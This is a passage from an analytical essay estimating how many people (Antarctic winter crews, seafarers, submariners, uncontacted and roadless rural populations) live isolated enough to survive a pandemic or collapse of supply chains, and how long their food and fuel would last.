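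On a random day of the year, there would be about a 48% chance that McMurdo was closed when a sudden catastrophe struck and a 71% chance that the South Pole was, based on the 2025 dates. If a pandemic took weeks to spread, managers would have time to stop the flights in any season, provided they recognised the danger.

### If the relief ship never came

Each station has to start winter with enough food and fuel to last until it reopens, at least eight and a half months' worth at the South Pole and nine at Concordia. Stations that depend on one ship a year need at least a year's supply. Managers normally add a reserve, which varies in size by station.

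McMurdo's deliveries give some idea of how long its stores might last. In early 2026, after an American icebreaker opened an 11 km channel through the ice, a tanker delivered more than 23 million litres of fuel (Baird Maritime's *US Coast Guard icebreaker completes Antarctic deployment*). A cargo ship then brought 372 pieces of freight, including what DVIDS's *MSC Chartered Ship Arrives at McMurdo Station*, a US military news release, calls "supplies needed for the year's survival".

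If the ship left a full year's food in late January and the outside world collapsed during the winter, the stores would still hold the food meant for the next summer's staff. Roughly 950 people would have eaten about 105,000 daily rations over the roughly 110 days from early October to late January. The 188 winterers could live on those rations for about 18 months. The real figure could be well below that, because aircraft also bring food in summer.

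McMurdo's fuel might last even longer if the crew abandoned most of the station. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, so one megawatt of heat, enough for several large buildings, would take about 2,400 litres a day. A tenth of the 2026 delivery would last more than two and a half years at that rate. But the delivery normally also has to fuel aircraft and supply the South Pole, so much of it could be gone before winter, and small inland stations have less fuel to spare.

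Without deliveries, heat would be the first necessity to fail at most inland stations, either because the fuel ran out or because something broke. Generators provide electricity, and their waste heat helps to warm the buildings and melt ice for water. If they stop, pipes freeze and the piped water supply fails within hours or days. The crew could still melt snow on a stove as long as any fuel remained. Melting enough for 12 people to drink and cook with, at five litres each per day, would take less than two litres of diesel a day even if half the heat escaped. However, the stove could not heat a large station.

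An Antarctic station can lose power suddenly in winter, but its crew may be able to restore some heat or power. In April 1982 a fire destroyed the power plant at Vostok and killed one man. The other 20 lived through the rest of the winter with an old generator and homemade stoves. In July 2014 the 13 people at Britain's Halley station lost power and heating for 19 hours before they restored some of the supply. The Vostok crew had plenty of fuel, but without a relief ship a crew could eventually run out.

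Coastal crews could eat seals and penguins and burn blubber for fuel. In 1903 the ice crushed the ship of a Swedish expedition, leaving its members in three separate places on and around the Antarctic Peninsula. They lived through the winter largely on seal and penguin, and all but one survived until an Argentine ship rescued them that November. Their experience is evidence that a crew could survive a second winter, but not that it could settle permanently, because they were stranded for only months. Most of today's staff have also never killed a seal. Inland crews have nothing to hunt. COMNAP's *USA Antarctic Station Catalogue* (2017) lists an indoor hydroponic garden at the South Pole station, but the plants need heat and electric light, and such gardens supply salad more than calories.

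### Infections in winter and summer

A winter crew that starts out healthy should encounter no new infections until the first visitors arrive, but it can bring one with it. British researchers reported in 1973 that, after 17 weeks without outside contact, six of the 12 men at an Antarctic base caught colds one after another. Laboratory tests did not identify the cause. Someone may have carried a virus without symptoms all that time, or it may have survived on an object. In either case, a two- or three-week quarantine before departure cannot exclude every infection.

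COVID-19 spread around the world in March 2020, just as many stations were closing for the winter. National programmes cut their staff and introduced quarantine and testing before travel. At some stations, crews left cargo for 72 hours and disinfected it before handling it. At least 1,000 people at 38 stations stayed free of the virus all winter, according to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a review of early responses to the pandemic.

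*How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* (Liggett, Frame and colleagues, 2024) describes the outbreaks in the table. All of them began between November and January, when ships and planes were again bringing in summer staff.

| Station | Date | People infected |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardo O'Higgins (Chile) | December 2020 | 58 in the final count |
| Princess Elisabeth (Belgium) | December 2021 | 16 of a party of 25 |
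| Esperanza (Argentina) | January 2022 | 24 |
| McMurdo (United States) | By November 2022 | About 10% of staff |
| Dumont d'Urville (France) | November 2022 | 20 of 21 staff |
| Scott Base (New Zealand) | January 2023 | Number not given |

At O'Higgins, officials first announced 36 cases, in 26 soldiers and 10 civilian maintenance workers. A navy support ship with a crew of 208 had sailed in the area from 27 November to 10 December, and three people aboard also tested positive. The ship or the workers probably brought the virus, although nobody seems to have established which. *Detection of SARS-CoV-2 in Wastewater Associated with Scientific Stations in Antarctica* reports no severe illness in the outbreak.

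The Belgian party reached Princess Elisabeth through South Africa, and members tested positive seven days into the expedition. All 25 had been fully vaccinated. Liggett and colleagues say the variant was presumably Omicron, and that it is unclear whether the travellers infected anyone on the way. Princess Elisabeth operates only in summer, so its outbreak is better evidence about how infections reach Antarctica than about winter crews.

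The French outbreak shows what might happen if a deadly infection arrived with the last flight of summer. Staff share kitchens, bathrooms and workshops, and the very dry air aggravates respiratory illness. No station has intensive care, and evacuation is generally impossible in winter. A lethal virus could kill most of a crew before midwinter. National programmes have reported no COVID-19 deaths, but they send healthy and fairly young adults, and most outbreaks came after vaccination.

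A global pandemic would probably not kill all the crews in winter, because few people travel between distant stations then and an infection at one could not reach most of the others. The exceptions are the clusters on Ross Island and King George Island, where people can visit neighbouring stations. Antarctica would therefore offer some 30 or more separate chances of survival in winter. It would offer far fewer in summer, when aircraft link the stations to one another and to cities in Chile, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand.

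### Winter crews as founders

Winterers are healthier and more practically skilled than a random group of the same size. A crew usually includes a doctor, mechanics, an electrician and a cook, and most members have passed medical checks. At Ukraine's Vernadsky station, selection has included individual assessments of disease risk using genetic information, according to *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*. Still, surgical problems and injuries made up between 8% and 54% of requests for medical help across nine expeditions there. After a catastrophe, the crew would have to treat such cases with the supplies already at the station.

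Women are usually a minority of winter crews, and some small crews have none. If a quarter of 1,100 winterers were women, the continent would have about 275, but a crew of 12 might have only three. Most crew members are in their twenties to fifties, so some would be too old to have children by the time they reached a place where they could raise them.

Only two stations are known for civilian settlements where families have lived: Villa Las Estrellas, beside Chile's Frei base on King George Island, and Fortín Sargento Cabral, at Argentina's Esperanza base. Emilio Palma, born at Esperanza in January 1978, was the first person known to have been born on the continent, and at least nine more births followed. Chile has required long-term residents of Villa Las Estrellas, including children, to have their appendixes removed before arriving because surgical help is far away.

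These families show that people can bear and raise children in Antarctica when supplies arrive regularly. The settlements are not self-sustaining, because the families come on temporary postings, live on imported food and then go home. Helicopters evacuated nine unvaccinated people from Esperanza during a COVID-19 outbreak.

No Antarctic crew could grow enough food to stay permanently. Less than 1% of the continent is free of ice, and none of it is farmland. Survivors would have to leave while they still had fuel, preferably in summer. Crews at the South Pole and Concordia might first drive to the coast, since tractor convoys already haul supplies along those routes. The South Pole route is about 1,600 km long.

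The crews on King George Island have the shortest route out, but they would still have to cross more than 800 km of some of the roughest ocean in the world to reach Cape Horn. Ernest Shackleton and five others sailed about 1,300 km from Elephant Island to South Georgia in an open boat in 1916, so such a voyage is possible, but one success is little evidence of the odds. From McMurdo, the nearest large landmass is New Zealand, more than 3,000 km away, and a ship may need an icebreaker to reach the station. Few winter crews have a vessel fit for either journey. Most would survive only until their stores ran out, unless some of the thousand or so people working on ships in Antarctic waters survived and came back for them.

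## Ships at sea and submarine crews

Far more people are on ships than in Antarctica, and ships are at sea year-round. A cargo crew on the open ocean meets nobody for days or weeks, then enters a port where pilots, dockworkers and agents come aboard. The crew of a missile submarine can go for months without meeting anyone. Both crews live on food from shore, so their chances of survival depend on how long it lasts and where they can go when it runs out.

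### How many people are at sea

Merchant seafarers are the best-documented group. The *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), by the industry associations BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, estimates that the world's 85,148 merchant ships need 2,547,790 certified seafarers and that 2,565,580 are available. Riviera's shipping-press article *Day of the Seafarer* contrasts this with the 1.8 million cited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Neither figure is the number aboard at one time, because seafarers go home on leave after several months and companies employ more than one person for each place on a ship.

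If shipping companies employ 1.5 to 2 people for each place aboard, the 2.55 million jobs mean that 1.3 to 1.7 million people are aboard at any one time. Ships probably spend half to two thirds of their time away from port, so about 640,000 to 1.1 million seafarers are at sea. The same calculation with the IMO's figure gives 450,000 to 800,000.

In 2020, shipping organisations said that about 150,000 seafarers a month had to be relieved by a new crew. If each stays aboard for six to eight months, roughly 900,000 to 1.2 million are aboard at any time. This fits the lower estimate better, though the fleet has grown since. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping estimate that demand for seafarers has grown by 35% since 2021, while the number of ships has grown by 14%. They also refined their methods, so some of the growth in demand may not be real.

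The table adds the other groups, which have rounder starting figures and weaker assumptions. It includes only fishing vessels at least 24 metres long, because most of the world's fishers work close to shore and go home the same day.

| Group | Steps | People at sea at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant seafarers, including cruise ship staff | 1.8–2.55 million jobs, divided by 1.5–2, with half to two thirds of ships away from port | 450,000–1.1 million |
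| Cruise passengers | About 35 million a year for a week each, or 670,000 aboard, with half to two thirds at sea | 335,000–450,000 |
| Fishing crews on larger vessels | 45,000–70,000 vessels with 15–20 people each, half of them at sea | 340,000–700,000 |
| Naval crews | A guess, since navies rarely publish totals | 100,000–200,000 |

Between about 1.2 and 2.5 million people are at sea, or one in every 3,000 to 7,000 people alive. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times the winter population of Antarctica. But many of these people would be within a day or two of a port and expecting to enter it.

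Most people at sea are men. Women made up about 1% of merchant seafarers in the 2021 edition of the workforce report, and fishing and naval crews are mostly male too. Cruise ships are the main exception. A large one may carry 5,000 people, including doctors and many women, but it normally takes on fresh food every week or two, and many of its passengers are past childbearing age.

### Seafarers who could not go home

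When governments closed their borders in March 2020, crews could not leave their ships or fly home. By the end of the year, the IMO estimated that about 400,000 seafarers were still aboard after their contracts had ended, perhaps a third of everyone on merchant ships. A similar number were waiting ashore to replace them. International labour rules normally limit a seafarer's continuous time aboard to less than 12 months, but some people stayed for 18 months or longer.

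This episode, known as the crew-change crisis, is good evidence that people can live and work on a cargo ship for more than a year, although many became exhausted and some could not get medical treatment ashore. It is of little use for estimating how long a ship could last without outside supplies, because ports kept providing food, water and fuel.

A crew with no port to go to would probably run out of food before fuel if it stopped sailing. A bulk carrier with 1,500 tonnes of fuel can sail for 50 days at 30 tonnes a day. At anchor, with one generator burning three tonnes a day, the same fuel would last about 500 days. The food on board might last one to three months, or longer if the crew caught fish. Many ships make fresh water with waste heat from the main engine, so an anchored crew might also have to ration water or collect rain.

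How long a ship could feed people would depend largely on its cargo. A ship carrying 60,000 tonnes of wheat holds enough energy to feed 100,000 people for more than two years, if they could keep it dry. A ship carrying cars or iron ore has only the crew's own food stores.

During the crisis, ships were only partly isolated from outside contact. Few seafarers went ashore, but port workers still boarded. In 2026 crews were trapped again, in the Middle East Gulf, where Riviera reports that the IMO was coordinating evacuations. Staying aboard does little to protect a crew whose ship is in a war zone.

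### Infections aboard in 2020

Ships were among the first places where COVID-19 spread visibly, because everyone aboard shared the same air, corridors and dining rooms. The table gives approximate counts from health investigators, navies and news reports at the time.

| Vessel | Type | People aboard | Known infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diamond Princess* | Cruise ship | 3,711 | 712 (19%) |
| *Greg Mortimer* | Small cruise ship | 217 | 128 (59%) |
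| *Theodore Roosevelt* | American aircraft carrier | About 4,800 | About 1,270 (27%) |
| *Charles de Gaulle* | French aircraft carrier | About 1,760 | Over 1,000 (about 60%) |
| *American Dynasty* | American fishing vessel | 122 | 104 (85%) |
| *Echizen Maru* | Argentine fishing vessel | 61 | 57 (93%) |
| *Dolfijn* | Dutch diesel-electric submarine | 58 | 8 (14%) |

These vessels all had outbreaks, so they can't be used to estimate how common outbreaks were. They do show that distance from land helps little once an infected person is aboard. The *Dolfijn* turned back about two weeks early, and its low case count may be partly due to that or to limited testing.

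The most troubling case is the *Echizen Maru*, whose crew fell ill after 35 days at sea, despite having spent 14 days in a hotel and tested negative before sailing. Nobody seems to have established how the virus got aboard. Perhaps the tests missed an infected crew member, and the virus spread through several people before anyone had symptoms. Like the colds at the British Antarctic base, the outbreak suggests that a short quarantine before departure is less reliable than it sounds.

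Blood samples taken before the *American Dynasty* departed showed that three people on the ship already had protective antibodies, and none of them caught the virus. Existing immunity can therefore protect part of a crew even at very close quarters, but in a pandemic caused by a new virus, a crew might have none.

The cruise ship *MSC Magnifica* was luckier. It left Italy in early January 2020, stopped letting passengers ashore in the middle of March, and reached Marseille on 20 April with no known cases. The operators had cut off contact before anyone brought the virus aboard, the same measure that protected American Samoa in 1918.

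Most cargo ships would not have the chance to isolate themselves before infection in a pandemic that spread unnoticed. A ship that calls at a port every two weeks would make at least one call, and probably two, during a month of silent spread. In 2020 the warning came early enough for many crews to take precautions. A more dangerous virus with a longer incubation period could be on thousands of ships before anyone knew it existed. Small crews might outlast it, since it would run out of people to infect within weeks, but only if enough of them survived to handle the ship.

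### How many submariners

Submarines leave port much less often than cargo ships, and their crews are much smaller than the figures above. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), counted between 130 and 150 nuclear-powered submarines worldwide. As of 2014, about 75 were American, 45 Russian, 13 British, 10 French and 10 Chinese. They said many of the Russian boats were awaiting repair.

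The American fleet has since shrunk to roughly 65 or 70, because old attack submarines are retiring faster than new ones enter service. Britain has about ten. China has added boats, and India now operates its own. The world total is probably still within the 2017 range, though public counts differ over which boats are active.

Far fewer submarines are at sea at any one time than are in service. Turchin and Green guessed that half were at sea, a number they gave as 35 to 70 boats, but a table in the same paper lists only ten, with about 1,000 people aboard. Navies keep the true number secret. If a quarter to a third of 140 boats are out, with 100 to 150 people on each, there are 3,500 to 7,000 submariners at sea, though the total could easily be lower.

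Not all submarine crews would be isolated. Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, often visit ports. HMS *Audacious* spent 363 days away from its base, but the Royal Navy (2023) says that the crew rotated and took leave during planned maintenance. Missile submarines are a better example of isolation because their job is to stay hidden continuously. Most have two crews that take turns, so at most half of a boat's trained people can be at sea at once.

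### Seven months under water

Writers on refuges have usually put a submarine's endurance at about 90 days, and Turchin and Green called three months the longest known time under water. Recent British patrols have lasted more than twice as long.

Britain keeps at least one of its four *Vanguard*-class missile submarines at sea at all times. According to *Under pressure*, by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), patrols by the previous class rarely exceeded 60 to 70 days. One *Vanguard*-class boat returned in March 2025 after 204 days (Navy Leaders, *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record*, 2025), and another returned that October after more than 200 (UK Defence Journal, *Vanguard submarine welcomed home after deterrent patrol*). In April 2026 HMS *Vanguard* completed a 205-day patrol, which CND counted as the ninth in a row to last more than five months.

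HMS *Vengeance* then broke the record with a 217-day patrol, leaving on 12 April 2026 and returning on 15 November with its crew of about 140 (Altman and Newdick, *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*, 2026). Fakti's *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record* notes that analysts worked this out from sightings at the base, and that the Ministry of Defence does not disclose patrol lengths.

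Longer patrols make it more likely that a crew left port before a virus began to spread. Suppose a virus spreads for 30 days before anyone recognises it. If a submarine is at a random point in a 70-day patrol when the virus is recognised, there is a 57% chance that it sailed before the spread began. For a 217-day patrol, the chance is 86%. A crew that sailed before the spread began would be free of the virus unless somebody joined the boat at sea.

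Food limits the length of these patrols. The reactor runs for years, and the Royal Navy's profile *HMS Vanguard (S28)* describes a boat that makes its own water and oxygen, with a range "limited only by the amount of food onboard". The Royal Navy's profile *HMS Vengeance* states that a patrol could theoretically last for years.

In practice, the designers provided for three or four months at sea. Popular Science's *Nuclear submarine returns from record-breaking 217 days underwater* reports that sailors now stack extra provisions in corridors and any other space they can find. The Sunday Post reported that one crew began to run out of food on a recent deployment while waiting for another boat to relieve them. According to Navy Leaders, outsiders do not know whether the boat that returned in March 2025 took on supplies partway. If it did, 204 days overstates its endurance and isolation.

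Storage space limits a submarine's food supply more than weight does. At 1.7 kg per person per day, the figure Turchin and Green give for space rations, 140 people need about 52 tonnes for 217 days, a small load for a boat of 15,000 tonnes. Turchin and Green calculated that an American *Ohio*-class submarine could carry 1,416 tonnes of supplies in place of its 24 missiles, enough for its 155 people for five years at 5 kg a day each. No existing missile crew has nearly that much. On average, a catastrophe would happen about halfway through a boat's patrol, so a crew that set out with supplies for seven months might have enough left for three or four months, or perhaps five or six on short rations.

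The machinery would last longer than the food. Turchin and Green put the limit at about five years without an overhaul in port, because hulls corrode and parts break. Altman and Newdick describe *Vengeance* coming home covered in algae, visibly rusty and missing many of its sound-absorbing tiles. Fire damage or a failed pump that a dockyard could repair might end a patrol much sooner.

Crews have so far put up with the conditions. The Sunday Post describes patrols without days off and 20-second showers every two days. But these sailors knew relief was coming, even if late. After a catastrophe, crews would be grieving for their families and would have no date for relief, and no crew has been through a patrol in that state.

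Submarine crews might not learn of the catastrophe immediately. The boat sends no messages while on patrol, and Popular Science reports that each sailor receives at most 120 words a week from home, which officials screen and may censor. Some missile submarines were on patrol as COVID-19 spread in early 2020, and news reports at the time suggested that their crews might hear about it only on the way home. Nobody has published infection records for those patrols. A crew that sailed early enough would have been safe from the virus, but could lose that protection within a day of returning to base if it didn't know about the outbreak.

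### Women in submarine crews

Until recently most submarine crews were entirely male. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010, and Britain's first female submariners qualified in 2014. Turchin and Green wrote just after the US Navy had selected 50 enlisted women for *Ohio*-class boats. They thought too few women were at sea to sustain a population, because the 50 were divided among several crews and most of the crews were ashore.

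There are more now. In 2024 the US Navy commissioned USS *New Jersey*, its first attack submarine designed from the start for crews of men and women. Women make up about 10% of Britain's navy as a whole, and if a submarine had the same share, a crew of 140 would include 14. (What 14 women and 126 men could become is a question for the evidence on founding groups.)

A crew's ability to repopulate also depends on more than the number of women aboard. Popular Science reports that in 2022 Sophie Brook, one of Britain's first female submariners, described a "constant campaign of sexual bullying", and that the head of the navy apologised in 2024 after more women came forward. The navy dismissed, demoted or disciplined dozens of men because of what investigators found. After a catastrophe, no court or senior command ashore would be left to protect the women in a surviving crew, and whether they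 had children would have to be their own decision.

Turchin and Green proposed the cheap measures of making existing submarine crews half female and supplying them with seeds, educational books and survival equipment. They estimated that this would create 20 to 60 refuges. Without these changes, they wrote, submarines could serve as refuges "only incidentally, and not very effectively". No navy has announced that it will adopt the idea, and an all-volunteer service would struggle to recruit enough women to fill half its submarine posts.

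### When a crew has to land

Every crew must eventually go ashore. Cargo ships would land first, within weeks or a few months, and many captains would head for home. Their crew members might want to go to different countries. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping report that the Philippines, India, China, Russia and Indonesia supply 56% of the world's seafarers, and people from several of these countries often serve on the same ship.

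Landing during a pandemic would end the crew's protection. A port with survivors might still have the infection, while an empty one would probably be safer if the disease spread only between people. A cautious crew could anchor offshore, ask questions by radio, send one or two people ashore in a lifeboat and then isolate them for several weeks. This might show whether the port was safe without exposing the whole crew.

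Remote islands would be more attractive, but their people would have good reason to refuse ships permission to land. Even a healthy crew could not easily prove that it was healthy, as the *Echizen Maru* shows. One large cruise ship could also land more than 20 times the population of Tristan da Cunha, and the island could not feed them. Islanders might gladly accept a cargo ship with 20 engineers, deckhands and cooks, some diesel and a hold full of rice, once it had completed a long quarantine at anchor.

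Submariners could wait longer before choosing where to settle. Turchin and Green suggest that they first sample the surface, look for other survivors and make short trips ashore. The submarine's reactor could then supply a coastal settlement with electricity, as long as people who knew how to run it were still alive. But a *Vanguard*-class boat is 150 metres long and needs deep, sheltered water, and a suitable anchorage may have no farmland beside it. The crew would also have to learn to farm, with whatever seed and tools it could find on land.

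Turchin and Green concede that in most plausible catastrophes more people would survive on land than in submarines. They guess that a submarine refuge would have a 1 to 10% chance of success, depending on the event, and this assumes boats better prepared than today's. Ships and submarines might therefore be most useful for reaching other people. Turchin and Green warn that even thousands of survivors might die out if they were scattered across the Earth, injured and unprepared. A working ship could bring some of them together while its fuel lasted, provided nobody aboard was infected.

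## How many people live beyond transport and supply networks

At any moment, between about 1.2 and 2.5 million people are at sea. About 1,100 spend the winter in Antarctica, and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted peoples. Far more people live in remote villages, but nobody knows how many of them could manage without the rest of the world. Censuses record where people live and often their work, but not how long a household would last if deliveries stopped.

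The total also depends on what counts as remote. A family in a forest village in the Congo basin may live two days from the nearest town and grow nearly everything it eats. A mining camp in the Australian desert may be just as far from a town, yet receive all its food by truck. Researchers have mapped distance in detail but not dependence on outside supplies, so an estimate has to start with distance.

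### Travel time to a city

Weiss and colleagues published the best-known map of distance from cities in *Nature* in 2018. It shows the travel time by land or water from any point to the nearest city, defined as an urban area with more than 50,000 people in 2015. Nelson, Weiss and colleagues explain the method in *A suite of global accessibility indicators* (2019). The researchers divided the Earth's surface into cells about 1 km across and estimated the time needed to cross each one. They gave cells with a road, railway or navigable river the speed of that transport, and other cells a walking speed based on slope and vegetation. They added time for crossing national borders. A computer then found the quickest route from every cell to a city.

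Suppose a village is 10 km by forest path from a road, and the road runs another 60 km to the city. At 3 km/h on the path and 60 km/h on the road, the journey takes about four hours and twenty minutes, most of it on the path.

The University of Twente's *A new global map to assess inequality in accessibility* reports that 50.9% of people in low-income areas live within an hour of a city, compared with 90.7% in high-income areas. In 2015, about 0.65 billion people lived in low-income countries, 5.5 billion in middle-income countries and 1.2 billion in high-income countries. If the share for middle-income countries lies between the other two, roughly 0.9 to 3.1 billion people worldwide lived more than an hour from a city.

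Nelson and colleagues extended the 2018 map to nine sizes of settlement, starting at 5,000 people, and found that over 1.3 billion people lived in towns it had treated as countryside. The populations they list for all nine sizes add up to about 5.2 billion, which leaves some 2.2 billion people outside settlements of 5,000 or more.

They also checked their travel times against Google's estimates for 47,812 journeys. Their times were usually shorter, with a median difference of about 17%. But these were drives between settlements on the road network, so the check is a weak test of the map's accuracy for someone walking through forest. The map covers only land north of 60°S, so it leaves out Antarctic stations and ships.

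Travel-time estimates often assume a vehicle that remote people may not have. Tejedor-Garavito, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating geographical access to healthcare services for children unvaccinated against diphtheria*, used maps by Weiss and colleagues of the time needed to reach a clinic or hospital. Across 18,424 districts in 99 low- and middle-income countries, the average was 44 minutes with motor transport and 221 minutes on foot. In one district of Papua New Guinea, the average walk was 8.1 days. If fuel ran out, nearly everyone would have to walk.

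Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring global human accessibility to essential daily necessities and services*, mapped walking times at 30-metre resolution and found that rural people in 166 of 276 countries and territories needed an hour or more on average to reach everyday services. In *Continental-scale assessment of spatial food market accessibility in Africa*, the average walk to a food market for people in the hinterland, the most remote of four classes, ranges from about eight hours in West and Southern Africa to almost 18 hours in Middle Africa.

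### Roads that stay open all year

The Rural Access Index is the percentage of a country's rural people who live within 2 km of an all-season road, a walk of 20 to 30 minutes in most regions. According to the World Bank's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), a road does not count as all-season if it is likely to be impassable for seven days or more a year to the vehicles people normally use. The road need not be paved.

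The World Bank publishes the index country by country and had no plans for a global total. By 2019 it had data for just over 30 countries, mostly in Africa. The series in Our World in Data's *Share of rural population living near a road* (2025) ends in 2021.

Sun, Li and Zhou (2023), in *Rural Access Index*, combined a population map with OpenStreetMap, a road map that volunteers maintain, to count the rural people living more than 2 km from a suitable road. They found 1.173 billion across 203 countries and territories, including 230 million in India and 75 million in Nigeria. Madagascar had the lowest share of rural people within 2 km of such a road, at 16%.

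This figure is rough. Sun and colleagues judged whether a road was open all year from its category on the map, so some of the roads they counted may wash out every rainy season, which would make the total too low. OpenStreetMap also lacks some roads altogether, which makes the total too high. Their statement that every African country has more than five million people without road access must be wrong, because Seychelles has only about 100,000 inhabitants. The overall total is more believable, since it implies that about a third of the world's roughly 3.4 billion rural people lack a good road nearby. Azavea's *Calculating rural road access globally using open datasets* also gives a total of more than a billion, but the company used the same road map and population data from the same producer, so its estimate is hardly an independent check.

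People without a road may still have good transport. The World Bank cites trails and footbridges in Nepal, river channels and jetties in Bangladesh, and coastal shipping to the outer islands of Indonesia and the Philippines. Most rural settlements in the Amazon and Congo basins have little or no road access, but many are on a river. The billion people far from a road therefore include many who receive goods regularly by boat, on foot or by motorcycle.

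### Whether rural people are missing from the maps

These counts depend on gridded population maps, which give an estimated population for each small square of land. Mapmakers start with census totals for districts. The simplest method spreads a district's people evenly across its area. Other methods use satellite images, buildings, night lights and roads to estimate where in the district people live.

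Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five of these maps against records from dams. When a reservoir fills, people in the valley have to move, and dam authorities often report how many. The researchers found 307 reservoirs in 35 countries with both a reported count and a known outline. They added up the people each map showed inside the outline five to nine years before the dam was completed, and raised the result by 23% because the outlines were smaller than the reservoirs' reported areas. For example, the Na Hang reservoir in northern Vietnam, finished in 2008, displaced 4,000 people, so they compared that number with the maps for 2000.

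All five maps showed far too few people. The shortfall ranged from 53% in WorldPop, the most accurate, to 84% in GHS-POP, the least accurate. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% in its map for 2000 to 32% in its map for 2010. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had no dam records to test later maps against. Because all five maps were too low, the researchers suspected that the censuses used to make them had missed people, and asked whether the United Nations' estimate of the world's population might miss a significant number too. They acknowledged that the 307 valleys were not a representative sample of the countryside.

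Some of the mapmakers answered in December 2025. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, in *Reply to*, point out that the maps treat lakes and rivers as permanent and leave out buildings that have since disappeared. The maps therefore treat a valley that is now under water as if nobody ever lived there, and place its former residents nearby. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* reports that the differences largely disappear when the comparison extends 5 km beyond each reservoir. The team estimates that this kind of misplacement affects between 1.2% and 1.9% of rural people. The team is defending its own products, but its explanation is sound, and reservoirs are therefore an unusually bad place to test these maps.

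Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Billions uncounted?*, that families may leave a valley long before the dam is finished. At Brombachsee, in Germany, the project took almost 30 years to complete, and the authorities bought the settlements early on. At the nearby Rothsee only about 13 people had to move, so miscounting a few people produces a large percentage error. They also object that China accounts for 203 of the 307 sites. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their analysis without China and called the results very similar. Koebe and colleagues reply that the results for individual maps changed a lot, with the shortfall falling from 67% to 12% in GRUMP and rising from 53% to 71% in WorldPop.

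Koebe and colleagues calculate that errors this large, if they applied everywhere, would mean 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. Even the lower figure may be too low. If the recorded rural population of 3.24 billion were 32% too low, the true number would be 3.24 ÷ 0.68, or nearly 4.8 billion, and 1.5 billion people would be missing. It is much more plausible that the maps put people in slightly the wrong place.

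Misplacing people on a map affects counts of remote people more than counts of the whole population. Koebe and colleagues note that mapmakers typically assign people from small hamlets to the nearest larger settlement, and report similar problems in detecting small settlements in the Colombian Amazon. This leaves the rural total unchanged but moves the hamlet's people closer to a road on the map. A shift of 5 km is more than twice the distance used in the Rural Access Index, so someone without road access could be counted as having it. The same shift would hardly affect the count of people who live two days from a town.

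Mapping methods that spread a district's people evenly err in the opposite direction, because they put some people in forest or desert where nobody lives. Mapmakers also use access to help decide where people are. *High resolution global gridded data for use in population studies* recommends travel time to cities as a stand-in for population density. A count of remote people from a map built that way partly reflects the mapmakers' assumption that few people live in remote places.

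Population maps can disagree even for wealthy, well-connected countries. CIESIN's *Counting Coastal Populations* (2026) reports that estimates for low-lying parts of the United States coast in 2020 differed by up to 6.4 million people, or 19%.

These errors do not change the order of magnitude of the roadless population. If the mapmakers are right and all the misplaced people belong among those without a road, the total would rise by about 65 million, to 1.24 billion. If WorldPop's counts were 32% too low everywhere, the total would rise to 1.7 billion. If a quarter of the people Sun and colleagues counted as roadless live beside roads that the volunteers have not yet mapped, it would fall to about 0.9 billion.

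### How many could do without imports

The access maps don't show what people grow or buy. Most foragers, herders and subsistence farmers are among the billion or so people without a good road, but most still need some goods from outside. They buy salt, cloth, metal tools and medicine, and herders often trade animals for grain. Many farming families sell part of their harvest and buy food in the months before the next one.

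Some people in Africa live 8 to 18 hours' walk from a market, which suggests that they depend on trade very little. They cannot shop there every day, and must grow, gather or store most of what they eat. However, traders may still visit their villages, and the data may omit small local markets.

If 1% to 10% of the 1.17 billion people far from a road could live for years without imports, they would number 12 to 120 million. These percentages are guesses, and a survey of what remote households buy could change the result severalfold. Many people who need few imports are very poor, and if supplies stopped they would lose food aid, their last protection against a bad harvest.

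### Totals by definition

The table combines these estimates with those for uncontacted peoples, stations and ships. On land, most people who meet a narrow definition also meet the wider ones. Crews have their own rows because the access maps leave them out. The figure for remote villages and islands cut off for months is another guess. It assumes that snow, rain or infrequent shipping isolates 0.1% to 1% of the people without a good road.

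| Definition | People | Basis | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact and almost no imports: uncontacted peoples | About 10,000 (6,000–19,000) | Survival International's list; group sizes from Walker, Kesler and Hill | Pandemic; lost supply chain; partly to being hard to find |
| Contact, but little need of imports: some foragers, herders and subsistence farmers | 12–120 million | Guess of 1–10% of the total from Sun and colleagues | Lost supply chain |
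| Cut off for months, dependent on supply: Antarctic winter crews and submariners | 4,600–8,100 | CIA for stations; Turchin and Green for the number of submarines | Pandemic; for submariners, being hard to find |
| Cut off for months, dependent on supply: remote villages and small islands | 1–12 million | Guess of 0.1–1% of the total from Sun and colleagues | Pandemic, if it arrives while they are cut off |
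| At sea, usually for days or weeks | 1.2–2.5 million | Mainly the BIMCO and International Chamber of Shipping workforce report | Pandemic, for ships that left port before it spread |
| More than 2 km from an all-season road | 0.9–1.7 billion | Sun and colleagues, adjusted for map errors | Slower spread of infection; some local food |
| More than an hour from a city of 50,000 | 0.9–3.1 billion | Percentages from the University of Twente | Very little by itself |

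Estimates of how many people live beyond the reach of the modern world range from a few thousand to billions, and either could be right depending on the definition.

If a disaster only ended trade, the second row would matter most. Even if only 12 million people need few imports, they outnumber the uncontacted peoples by more than a thousand to one, and they already live in families and villages with neighbours to marry. The crews in the third row would run out of supplies within months or a few years.

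Most of those 12 to 120 million people would be much less protected from a pandemic, because they meet traders, visit relatives and go to market, even if the journey takes a day. Distance would slow an infection and give people with radios or phones time to close the paths, as some Alaskan villages did in 1918.

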